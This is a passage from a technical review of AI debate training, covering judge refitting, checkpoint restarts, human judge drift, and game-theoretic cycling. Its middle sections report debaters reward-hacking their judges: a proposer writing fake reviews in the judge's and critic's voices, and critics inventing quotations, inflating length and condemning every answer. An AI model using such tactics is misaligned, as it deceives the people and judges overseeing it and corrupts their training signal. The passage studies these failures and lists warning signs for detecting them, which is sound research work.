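People can give fresh verdicts on any question they can judge, but the refitted judge model will learn their biases. Collecting these verdicts takes less time than live judging. At three to ten minutes per verdict, a new set as large as Arnesen and colleagues' 1,611 transcripts would take 80 to 270 hours, compared with 500 to 1,700 hours for a verdict on every transcript in one of their rounds. The new verdicts should be on the current debaters' transcripts, because an older judge model is most likely to be wrong about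 those.

A developer can also keep the earlier judge models and combine them with the latest one. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, averaging their weights, and taking the lowest score. With reward models of 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest had come close by the fourth round to the results from pooled data.

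### Restarting or continuing

If training continues from the latest checkpoint, the debaters keep what they have learned, including their bad habits. Restarting from the original model discards all of it. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting was the most robust choice. In the runs that continued from the latest checkpoint, the chat model over-optimised in the first and second rounds and never recovered. Its average true score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its outputs had become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to select from.

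A compromise is to start from weights partway between the previous round's starting point and its final model. In the simulation, this gave steadily better results from round to round, especially with the larger reward model, but it didn't catch up with restarting and couldn't recover the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might do so with more rounds.

The choice of starting weights is separate from the choice of reference model for the KL penalty. If the penalty in each round measures drift only from the previous round's model, the drift can build up. In the earlier example, judges prefer the longer of two equally good speeches 57% of the time. With β = 0.5, the KL-penalised optimum after one round has 64% long speeches, up from 50%. If each round's model becomes the next round's reference, the same preference raises the share to 76% in the second round, 84% in the third and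 just over 90% in the fourth. If the original model remains the reference, the share stays at 64%, even if training continues from the latest weights.

Wolf and colleagues changed the starting weights and the reference together, so their results don't separate the two effects. Their penalty for drifting from the reference was very weak. At 0.0001 per nat, a drift of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02, roughly the gap between two answers when one is preferred 50.5% of the time. The starting weights therefore probably mattered more than the reference in their experiment. A stronger penalty might make it safer to continue from the previous round's weights.

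Restarting has drawbacks too, because the debaters must relearn everything useful and may never develop skills that take longer than one round. It also makes sense only if something else has improved. If the judge is frozen, the debates are new and no speeches are stored, a restarted second round would just repeat the first with different random choices. Wolf and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues could benefit from restarting because each new judge had learned from earlier rounds.

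*RLoop* (2025) tries to keep the useful part of a run without keeping its final model. In the paper's runs of ordinary reinforcement learning, training reward rose for more than 700 steps, while accuracy on unfamiliar problems stalled or fell from about step 140. The RLoop method gathers solutions from many points in a run and uses them to train the starting model for the next cycle. This works when the developer can check which solutions are correct. The equivalent in debate would be to train the restarted model on winning speeches, but some of those would have won by exploiting the judge.

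A developer with a suitable probe set could instead continue from the checkpoint that gave the highest judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody can identify that checkpoint without known answers. For a developer who can pay for fresh labels but has no good probe set, the evidence favours pooling the transcripts, refitting the judge and restarting the debaters, although nobody has tested that combination in debate.

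### When the human judges change

A simulated human can stay the same for four rounds, but human judges may change. They may learn to recognise a common trick, or grow so used to it that they stop noticing it. They may read less carefully as a session goes on. Some will leave and new ones will replace them, and if the least accurate leave first, the group will become more accurate even if no judge has learned anything.

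No study of debate appears to have measured how judges change over repeated training rounds. Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one debate so that earlier debates couldn't influence later verdicts. This made their comparisons cleaner, but their results can't show learning or fatigue. In the older study by Michael and colleagues, people judged many debates and saw the correct answer after each one, which gave them a chance to learn. A developer who gives human judges similar feedback should expect their standards to change.

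Such changes make judge accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose judges are right about 78% of the debates in the first round and 78% in the second. The debates may be equally easy to judge, or the debaters may have become more misleading while the judges became more skilled. To find out, the developer can have the second round's judges also judge debates from the first. Let A(i, j) be the accuracy of round i's judges on round j's debates. Then

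A(2, 2) − A(1, 1) = [A(2, 2) − A(2, 1)] + [A(2, 1) − A(1, 1)].

The first bracket compares new debates with old ones under the same judges, and the second compares new judges with old ones on the same debates. If the second round's judges are right about 84% of the old debates, the judges have improved by 6 points and the new debates are 6 points harder to judge correctly. With 300 debates in each group, the difference between 84% and 78% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a developer would want closer to 1,000 in each group.

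The judges should see old and new debates in random order, without knowing which are which. Otherwise they might read the new ones more carefully, or reach all the old ones when they are tired. Nobody should judge a debate they remember. To tell whether verdicts changed because judges learned or because the pool of judges changed, the developer can compare returning judges with new ones.

Having old debates judged again is useful even when the correct answers aren't known, because the developer can count how many verdicts change. Some will change by chance. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will disagree on 32% of debates. The developer therefore has to compare disagreement between rounds with disagreement between judges in the same round.

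If the judges have changed, the pooled verdicts no longer reflect a single standard. If the new judges are more accurate on the probe set, the developer can have them judge the old transcripts again and replace the old verdicts, which keeps the variety of the old debates. If they are less accurate, perhaps because experienced judges have left, it is better to keep the old verdicts and retrain the judges before collecting more.

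## How debaters learn to exploit the judge, and what limits it

The most detailed account of how debaters learn to sway a frozen judge comes from Kenton and colleagues' mathematics runs, in which a smaller model was the judge. None of the training runs or simulations in this section used human judges.

### What a proposer learns without a critic

The judge was only slightly weaker than the debaters. When Kenton and colleagues had it solve the validation problems (those kept out of training), it got 66.7% right. The proposer began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge's eight votes on each solution determined the rewards.

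The researchers measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN)/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose decisions are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0.

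An invented example shows why they preferred MCC to judge accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 72 of those and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84% and its MCC is 0.50. Then the proposer learns to be more convincing, and the judge accepts all 80 correct solutions and 18 of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 82%, but MCC falls to 0.29 because the judge now rejects just 2 of the 20 wrong solutions.

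Something like this happened in the runs without a critic, where the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. The proposer learned to write with great authority, skip steps and declare problems flawed. It also wrote remarks in the voices of the judge and a nonexistent critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

In one transcript, a boss drops nine numbered letters onto a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer answered 128, but the correct answer is 704. It had assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first after lunch, although she might type it later or might already have typed it. Most of the proposer's solution was imaginary reviews in which the critic could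 find no flaw and the judge called the logic clean, and the real judge then voted for the proposer.

Such tricks seem to transfer easily between problems. When rewards came from the judge, the proposer earned almost as much on new problems as on those it had trained on, but the gap was much larger when rewards were based on the correct answers. Training on a fifth of the problems widened this difference between the two kinds of reward and made exploitation start sooner. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the model tricks that it then uses everywhere.

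### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The table gives peak accuracy on the validation problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 2.1 of the 4.7 points, or 45%, of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers. That percentage is rough because it is based on three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run on correct answers. The statistical analysis also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than accuracy staying near its peak.

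The debate runs also learned more slowly, which complicates the comparison because slower training could delay exploitation as well as learning. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. They report no critic-free run at the lower rate. However, if the debate runs were only learning more slowly, they should still have been improving. They levelled off about 40% of the way through and stayed there, which is consistent with a cross-play test between checkpoints.

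Some of the critiques helped the judge catch real errors, as debate is supposed to do. In one transcript, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and answered about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. In fewer than 100 words, the critic said that the proposer's value required an equation to have three positive roots, but that the equation had only one real root at that point. The judge checked this claim, found it correct and rejected the solution. The answer was off by less than 1%, so the judge would have struggled to notice the error without being told where to look.

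The proposer still relied on shortcuts late in debate training and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it no longer showed the other habits from the runs without a critic. Impersonating a critic is presumably less useful when a real one speaks next.

Kenton and colleagues also started training with a proposer instructed to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Its accuracy began much lower than with ordinary instructions but rose to about the same peak, both with and without a critic. Apparently, the proposer could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a planted error. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model may drop an instruction more readily than a bad habit learned in earlier training.

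### The critic exploits the judge too

The runs described so far limited how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote much longer speeches and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer speeches. Kenton and colleagues add in their blog post that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They think debaters trained with current models will exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

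The restriction was a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning and the proposer's opening solution had no word limit. Training was similar under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained steady.

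Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's strength to going second. The critic can read the solution and choose the objection that suits it best, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection. The researchers see some merit in this, since it forces the proposer to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution. But the critic also sometimes quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and it used bold type and capitals to announce a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw."

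A word limit also restricts honest critics. Pointing to one false step may take 50 words, but explaining why a long argument fails can take several hundred. The judge's instructions made this harder because the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. A critic who exposes a bad step hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out.

To see whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues trained one against a fixed proposer, with rewards based on the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but when it was trained to bring the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent to provide a clear signal or too unlikely to change its initial judgment.

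### Harsh critics and better proposals

A month before that paper appeared, Wells and colleagues had reported a run in which the critic exploited the judge much more severely. The debaters, copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, worked on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer spoke first, then the critic. One format ended there, and the other added a reply from the proposer and a second speech from the critic.

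In the longer format with the smaller judge, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in emotional language and insist that it fell short of a proof. In the longer format, the critic also learned to approve of the proposal in its first speech and denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer.

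Yet the proposals kept getting more accurate. With the smaller judge, both debate formats beat training on verdicts without a critic, though neither matched training on correct answers. With the stronger judge, the methods did not clearly differ, probably because that judge was nearly perfect at the start. These results come from one random seed per method. Wells and colleagues also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts, so debate's advantage over the baseline is less certain than the rise in accuracy.

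Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to the problems and models. The Qwen model could already solve and criticise most MATH problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it artificially by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Such a model has little mathematics left to learn, so it can improve mainly at persuasion. The debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained were more capable and worked on harder problems, so they had room to improve at both solving and criticising.

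Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules of the game. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that a proposal is wrong, nothing rewards it for honesty, and it has the last word. They expect similar behaviour with other models and problems.

The preliminary runs without word limits support their view, because the critic dominated there too, even though the problems were harder and the models stronger. A limit of 768 tokens allows well over 500 words, several times what the successful runs permitted. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, since the critic also spoke last in the successful runs. The evidence fits a combination of bad incentives and too much space to act on them, but neither team varied problem difficulty and critique length separately.

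Wells and colleagues suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that the critic's objection is baseless, or having both sides write their final speeches at the same time. They had not yet tested either change, and they acknowledge that fixing one exploit may only reveal a subtler one.

### Whether a failing judge matters

Proposals can improve while verdicts get worse, because the proposer learns from differences in reward between its own attempts. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct proposals and 40% of wrong ones. Then the critic learns to bluff, and the judge accepts only 20% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of proposals are correct, judge accuracy has fallen from 76% to 35%, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a correct proposal is still 15 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the proposer still gains by being right. It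 learns more slowly, because detecting the smaller difference takes nearly four times as many verdicts.

This also explains why exploitation by the proposer does more damage than exploitation by the critic. A proposer that impersonates the judge raises the reward for its own wrong answers, so it can earn reward that way instead of by solving the problem. A critic's bluff lowers the reward for right and wrong answers alike, so right answers may still earn more than wrong ones.

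The effect is limited because if the critic wins every debate, every proposal earns zero and the proposer learns nothing from the verdicts. This may be part of what went wrong in the runs without word limits. But a missing signal would only stop the proposer from improving, so something else must have made its accuracy collapse. One possible cause is the critic's training, which kept changing the weights that both roles share.

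Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty matters little as long as the proposer's opening solutions become correct. After training, users see only those solutions, and the critic's job is to attack them as hard as possible, much as a lawyer argues a client's case whatever the facts. Kenton and colleagues still list the critic's tricks among the main drawbacks of their method, because limits that restrain a dishonest critic may also prevent it from raising a valid objection.

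Using one model for both roles raises a further concern. According to the blog post, the main purpose of debate is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model rewarded for misbehaviour in training comes to misbehave more generally. A critic that wins by making things up is being rewarded for misbehaviour, and because it shares its weights with the proposer, the habit could affect the proposer too. Neither team measured whether the habit spread to other tasks. Separate weights for the two roles would reduce the risk but require roughly twice the memory.

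A dishonest critic would also be a problem if developers wanted to use it after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest occasionally running full debates on a deployed model's work to catch bad behaviour. A critic that objects to everything would help little with this, because its objections would no longer distinguish good work from bad.

### When another speech helps

A rebuttal helped only when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge until it could hardly solve problems on its own. The weakened judge's MCC held up best with a proposal, critique and rebuttal, less well without the rebuttal, and worst with the proposal alone. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order, and with the rebuttal it came close to its accuracy with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

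The weakened judge started with a lower MCC, but with a rebuttal its MCC declined no faster than the standard judge's had without one. Kenton and colleagues infer that how quickly a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at first. That fits the calculation above, in which a poor judge still provides a usable signal as long as it favours correct answers.

When arguing before the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer's rebuttal used capital letters and made accusations of its own, but it also gave the judge a reason to return to the mathematics. In one example, the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a correct derivative. The proposer restated the calculation, and the judge dismissed the objection.

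When the researchers told a critic to mislead this weaker judge, the critic invented arithmetic errors, and training did not stop it from doing so. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, but the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Wells and colleagues saw the same pattern.

### Does the critic need training?

Training the critic is the expensive and unstable part of debate, so it would help to know whether an untrained critic is good enough. The research group Arcadia Alignment investigated this in 2026 without training any model. It used best-of-N, which imitates training by generating many speeches and favouring those the judge scores highly.

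For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That makes more than 50,000 speeches, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the resulting debates. If the N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that the best of n random draws is the solution with rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

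The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above k, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below k. With N = 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of selection at n = 1 and about an 18% chance at n = 10, so raising n imitates harder training. The same formula with the ranking reversed strengthens the critic, because the critic does better when the judge gives the proposer a lower score. Researchers can strengthen either side separately, which is difficult to do in real training.

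The study covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding an unselected critique removed this effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Letting the proposer think for as many extra tokens as the debate used did not produce the same gains on programming or puzzles, but it worked better than debate on formal proofs.

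Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy in any of the three areas. A follow-up analysis helps explain why. Using several critiques of each solution helped a good deal, but mostly because averaging the judge's scores over them reduced the noise. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

In one published example, a selected critique persuaded the judge despite containing an arithmetic error. A program used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. A weak critique found no case where the formula failed, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique used a centre point with two neighbours as a counterexample. It gave the true average as 4 steps and the formula's result as 6, and the judge lowered the chance to zero. The first step reaches one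 neighbour, and each two-step trip after that has an even chance of reaching the other, so the true average is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The critic was still right that the formula failed.

Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude that training critics is useless, because the questions may have been too easy, or the selection too mild, for a stronger critic to show its value. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it can't reproduce a trick that a proposer learns on one question and uses on all the others. Judging from the critic-free runs, this carryover is a large part of how exploitation develops in training.

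Preliminary training results from Kenton and colleagues point the other way. With a fixed critic, the proposer did no better than without one, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The two findings are compatible if a fixed critic works at first but fails once the proposer has learned what it overlooks. The question is still open because the fixed-critic results are only preliminary.

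### Checking the critic's claims

Trained critics have a clearer advantage when something other than the judge verifies what they say. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to name one specific fault in another model's output, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An external validator then checked the statement against Wikipedia or ran the program on that input. The critic earned a reward only if the fault was real, so harsh language did not increase its reward.

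Trained critics outperformed fixed ones in these experiments. On eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model, the trained critic's method reached a factual precision of 0.889, compared with 0.867 for a method that checked every claim. It used about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000 because the critic learned where errors were likely.

Most questions people want to use debate for have no such validator, but parts of a debate may still be checkable. Software could compare every quotation with the proposer's text, which would have caught the invented quotations that fooled the weakened judge. A developer could also run any calculation that a critic offers as a counterexample, including the one about the random walk.

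Reliable checking isn't always enough to prevent exploitation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models in a different format, prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, the estimator gives each a probability, and the prover chooses which to pursue. Much stronger models determined whether the final small claims were true. Even so, the debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning finds. The models may also have been too small to play the game well, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

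### Other remedies that failed

Kenton and colleagues tried several other ways to reduce exploitation, including showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to recognise, but the proposer exploited the judge faster than before. One reason may be that many pairs don't differ in correctness. If 70% of solutions are correct and the two are independent, both are right or both are wrong in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. In those pairs the judge must choose on some other basis, and the winner still gets the full reward.

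They also made the proposer divide its solution into short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly, possibly because the model put effort into formatting instead of mathematics. Allowing debates to end in a draw didn't help either. The critic ended up with the same adversarial style whether its prompt told it to be an honest broker or to make the strongest case against the solution.

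### Warning signs without an answer key

A developer training on questions without known answers can't measure the proposer's accuracy or the judge's MCC. But these experiments also produced changes that anyone reading the transcripts or tracking the rewards could see.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches get much longer | Critics without word limits in the runs by Kenton and colleagues | Subtle errors take longer to explain |
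| Bold type, capitals or emotional language | Critics in both training studies | The flaw is real and the style is superfluous |
| Remarks written in the voice of the judge or opponent | Proposers trained without a critic | Hardly any |
| Invented quotations | Critics before the weakened judge | None, apart from copying errors |
| The judge's assessments get shorter | The judge in critic-free runs, and the weakened judge in every format | Solutions have become easier to check |
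| A critic reverses its position in its last speech | The longer format used by Wells and colleagues | The critic noticed a real error late |
| One role wins nearly every debate | Critics without word limits | Nearly all proposals really are right, or wrong |

Some of these signs are more informative than others. Emphatic language and critics who had stopped conceding appeared even in runs where the proposer's accuracy held steady. Impersonation and invented quotations are more worrying, because an honest debater has little reason to use either. When the judge's assessments get shorter, a developer should read some of them to see whether the judge still checks the argument or only repeats it.

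A developer can sometimes use a lopsided win rate to calculate a minimum error rate for the judge. Suppose the developer has good reason to believe, perhaps from similar questions with known answers, that at least 70% of proposals are correct. A judge who accepts only 5% of proposals must then be rejecting correct ones in at least 65% of all debates.

Two further tests work even when the correct answers aren't known. The developer can remove the bold type, capitals and insults from a sample of critiques and have the judge decide again. If many verdicts change, style was influencing them. The developer can also replace a critique with one written for a different problem. A judge that attends to content should dismiss the irrelevant critique, so if it rejects almost as many proposals as before, the presence of any critique is enough to sway it.

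None of these signs would reliably reveal a subtle exploit, such as a plausible shortcut that the judge never questions. The proposers in the successful debate runs still used shortcuts, and only an answer key could show how many led to wrong answers. The signs also stop being useful if the developer penalises them during training. A debater that loses reward for capital letters will stop using them, even if it still misleads the judge.

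## Why two debaters trained against each other may not settle

A debater's reward depends on its opponent as well as on the judge. When training improves the critic, some of the proposer's old speeches start to lose, although neither the proposer nor the judge has changed. The proposer then adapts, which changes what works for the critic. This can lead both to better arguments, but it can also make them cycle, dropping a style once opponents have learned to answer it and returning to it once opponents have lost that habit.

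The theoretical case for debate is that honest answers win at equilibrium. If training cycles around the equilibrium without reaching it, that argument gives little reason to expect the trained model to answer honestly.

### A cycle with a perfectly consistent judge

Suppose a debater can argue in three styles: offering as many quotations as will fit (evidence), giving one simple, confident account (story), or targeting the opponent's weakest point (attack). Evidence beats story, story beats attack, and attack beats evidence, each 60% of the time. Attack beats evidence because a speech full of quotations usually contains a weak one. Two debaters using the same style each win half their debates.

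These win rates never change, so the judge is consistent. A group of judges can produce a cycle even if no member has circular preferences. Suppose 80% of the judges divide equally among three rankings, listed from best to worst: evidence–story–attack, story–attack–evidence and attack–evidence–story. The other 20% divide equally among the reverse rankings. Evidence then beats story, story beats attack, and attack beats evidence, each with 60% of the votes.

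Let e, s and a be the shares of debates in which the model uses evidence, story and attack. Against a copy of the model, the styles win with probabilities

- evidence: 0.5 + 0.1(s − a)
- story: 0.5 + 0.1(a − e)
- attack: 0.5 + 0.1(e − s)

The only equilibrium is to use each style a third of the time. Training follows the multiplicative-weights rule, a simplified version of reinforcement learning. Each update multiplies a style's share by exp(η × its win rate), with a step size η of 5, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If the shares start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the styles win 51%, 47% and 52% of the time, and the first update changes the shares to 0.523, 0.257 and 0.220.

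| Updates | Evidence | Story | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.491 | 0.168 | 0.340 |
| 8 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.555 |
| 12 | 0.131 | 0.334 | 0.535 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.607 | 0.267 |
| 20 | 0.295 | 0.605 | 0.100 |
| 24 | 0.629 | 0.290 | 0.081 |

After 24 updates, the shares have gone roughly once around the equilibrium and are further from it than at the start. The model has also become easier to beat, since an opponent that always attacks would win 53.4% of debates against it, up from 52% against the starting model. But no opponent could win more than 50.5% of debates against a debater that used the average of all 25 sets of shares, which is 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32.

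Cycling does not necessarily affect judge accuracy. But if attacks help the side with the wrong answer more than quotations do, accuracy will rise and fall as the model shifts between attacking and quoting.

The outward spiral is a general property of this kind of learning. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) describes earlier proofs that multiplicative weights moves away, in KL divergence, from any equilibrium in which both players use every option. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, play does not stay within a reasonable range of such an equilibrium. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), players whose updates included random noise still ended up using almost only one option at a time, even in rock-paper-scissors.

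A cycle requires every successful style to have a counter. If harsh criticism sways the judge whatever the proposer does, the critic will settle on harsh criticism. Something similar happened in the run by Wells and colleagues. No published debate run appears to have shown a clear cycle, and Kenton and colleagues saw none when they had nearby checkpoints debate each other.

### Average and last-iterate convergence

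Game theorists distinguish two ways repeated learning can converge to an equilibrium. In average-iterate convergence, the average of all the strategies used so far approaches the equilibrium, although the current strategy may keep changing. In last-iterate convergence, which is stronger, the current strategy itself approaches the equilibrium. The three-style example shows at most average-iterate convergence.

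*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that standard self-play algorithms guarantee convergence only for the average of the strategies played during training. That guarantee is little help to a developer who keeps only the final model. To use the average strategy, the developer would have to save every checkpoint and pick one at random for each question. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) consider storing and running all past models impractical.

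A developer could save perhaps 20 checkpoints instead of thousands, and choosing among them would at least avoid relying on the point in the cycle where training happened to stop. Averaging the checkpoints' weights would take fewer resources, but the resulting network wouldn't necessarily use each style as often as the original networks did on average.

### How a KL penalty damps the cycle

A KL penalty pulls the debater back towards a fixed reference model after every update. In the example, the rule becomes

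log p_new = (1 − ηβ) log p_old + ηβ log p_ref + ηw + constant,

where p is a style's share, w is its win rate and β is the strength of the penalty. The constant makes the shares add up to 1. With β = 0, this is the earlier rule.

With the starting shares as the reference, β = 0.02 and η still at 5, the shares after 24 updates are 0.416, 0.252 and 0.332. They are spiralling in towards the new equilibrium, and their distance from it has fallen by about three quarters.

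But the penalty also moves the equilibrium. The shares now settle at 0.375, 0.277 and 0.347, because the reference model favours evidence. An opponent that always attacks would win 51% of debates against this mixture, compared with 50% at the original equilibrium.

A stronger penalty makes the settled mix easier to beat. With β = 0.1, the shares settle at 0.497, 0.241 and 0.262, and constant attack wins 52.6% of debates against that mix, slightly more than the 52% it wins against the reference model. Training can therefore settle without making the debater harder to exploit.

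A weak penalty works only if the updates are small enough. In the example, with β = 0.02 the spiral turns inwards when η is below about 11, but with β = 0.002 η must be below about 1.2. A developer who weakens the penalty to keep the equilibrium close to the original may therefore have to lower the learning rate as well.

### Methods that aim for a stable final model

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same ideas to ordinary language model training. It treats preferences as a game between two models instead of giving each answer a score. Both models answer the same prompt, and each tries to give the answer that people prefer. At the equilibrium, no other model's answers would win more than half the comparisons against either one.

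*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose final model provably approaches the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. At each update, the current model competes against a blend of itself and the reference model. After T updates, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/T.

The extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues makes a provisional update against the current model, then returns to the current model and updates it against the provisional one. The debater thus responds to an estimate of its opponent's next version. Near the equilibrium in the three-style example, each ordinary update with η = 5 and no penalty increases the distance to equilibrium by about 4%. Each extragradient update reduces it by about 4% but requires evaluating two models.

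With a KL penalty, Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the equilibrium after T updates is at most

D₀(1 − ηβ)^T + 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β.

D₀ is the initial KL divergence from the equilibrium, |Y| is the number of possible responses, and σ² measures the noise in the estimated win rates. The first term shrinks by a constant factor with each update, so noise doesn't slow learning, but it does leave an error that further training can't remove. Averaging ten times as many independent verdicts per update would cut that error to a tenth, and halving β would double it.

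The proof assumes that the noise is independent and averages to zero, so it doesn't cover judges who consistently prefer confident phrasing. Their preference would become part of the game, and training would converge to an equilibrium that rewards it.

The proof also assumes that every possible response has its own adjustable parameter, and it requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1). With a million possible responses and β = 0.01, the first term would take about 200 million updates to fall by 63%. Real networks can learn much faster because they generalise between similar responses, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

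Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on a language model with 2 billion parameters, using another model of the same size in place of human judges. Their best checkpoints beat the reference model in about 77% of comparisons, while those from Nash-MD did so in about 73%. Another method, MPO, did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model but beat Nash-MD directly in 51% to 54% of comparisons, which doesn't fit a single scale of quality. This isn't a cycle, because both methods beat the reference model.

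### Anchoring to a moving average

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, extended the theory to some kinds of model whose responses share parameters, as they do in neural networks. They analysed simple self-play, in which a model repeatedly improves against its current self, and measured the model's distance from equilibrium by how much the best possible opponent could gain against it. That opponent changes after every update, so a step that improves the model against its old self can leave it more vulnerable to a new opponent.

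Tiapkin and colleagues' proof of last-iterate convergence therefore requires a sufficiently strong KL penalty and, when updates are noisy, larger and larger batches. They don't know whether the condition on the penalty is necessary or reflects a limitation of the proof. In their experiments with weak penalties, performance did sometimes get worse during training before it improved.

They add a second penalty that discourages the model from moving far from its own recent versions. In the practical version, called Nash Prox, this penalty is measured from a running average of the model's earlier weights. Because that average moves with the model, the penalty can slow each change without tying the final model to its starting point. A strong penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model would shift the equilibrium a long way.

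Tiapkin and colleagues compared the methods on artificial games with 100 options, using a small neural network and β = 0.01. Over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox came closest to equilibrium. EGPO's look-ahead step, which works well when every option has its own parameter, was not enough to stabilise the network.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on verdicts from a 2-billion-parameter judge model. A larger model then compared the results. Nash Prox beat simple self-play in 56% of comparisons and a version of DPO in 53%. These figures exclude the roughly 40% of comparisons in which the larger model's choice changed with the order of the answers.

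The comparison with simple self-play doesn't isolate the effect of the moving-average anchor, because each method used the settings that had worked best for it. Simple self-play had a penalty of 0.01 towards the reference model. Nash Prox had penalties of 0.001 towards the reference model and 0.01 towards the moving average, and it used a lower learning rate. The total penalties were nearly equal, but most of the Nash Prox penalty was towards the moving average.

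### Very large games

The three-style example has only three options, but a debater can choose from an astronomical number of speeches. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask whether learning is feasible in such games. They measure regret, which here is how much more a player would have won by always making the single choice that turned out best. In a zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium if both players' regret grows more slowly than the number of games played.

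No efficient algorithm can keep regret low in a game with N arbitrary options without help. Chen and colleagues therefore assume an oracle, a subroutine that finds the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. Even with the oracle, regret can grow with √N in the worst case. But if the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, an existing algorithm keeps expected regret over T games to the order of √(T ln N).

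Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible speeches, so ln N is about 693. Ignoring constant factors, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 games. The number of speeches is therefore not an obstacle in itself, provided that the oracle exists. In debate, the oracle would have to find the best speech against every past opponent, which is much of what training is supposed to achieve. The guarantee also covers only average play, so the final debater could still be cycling.

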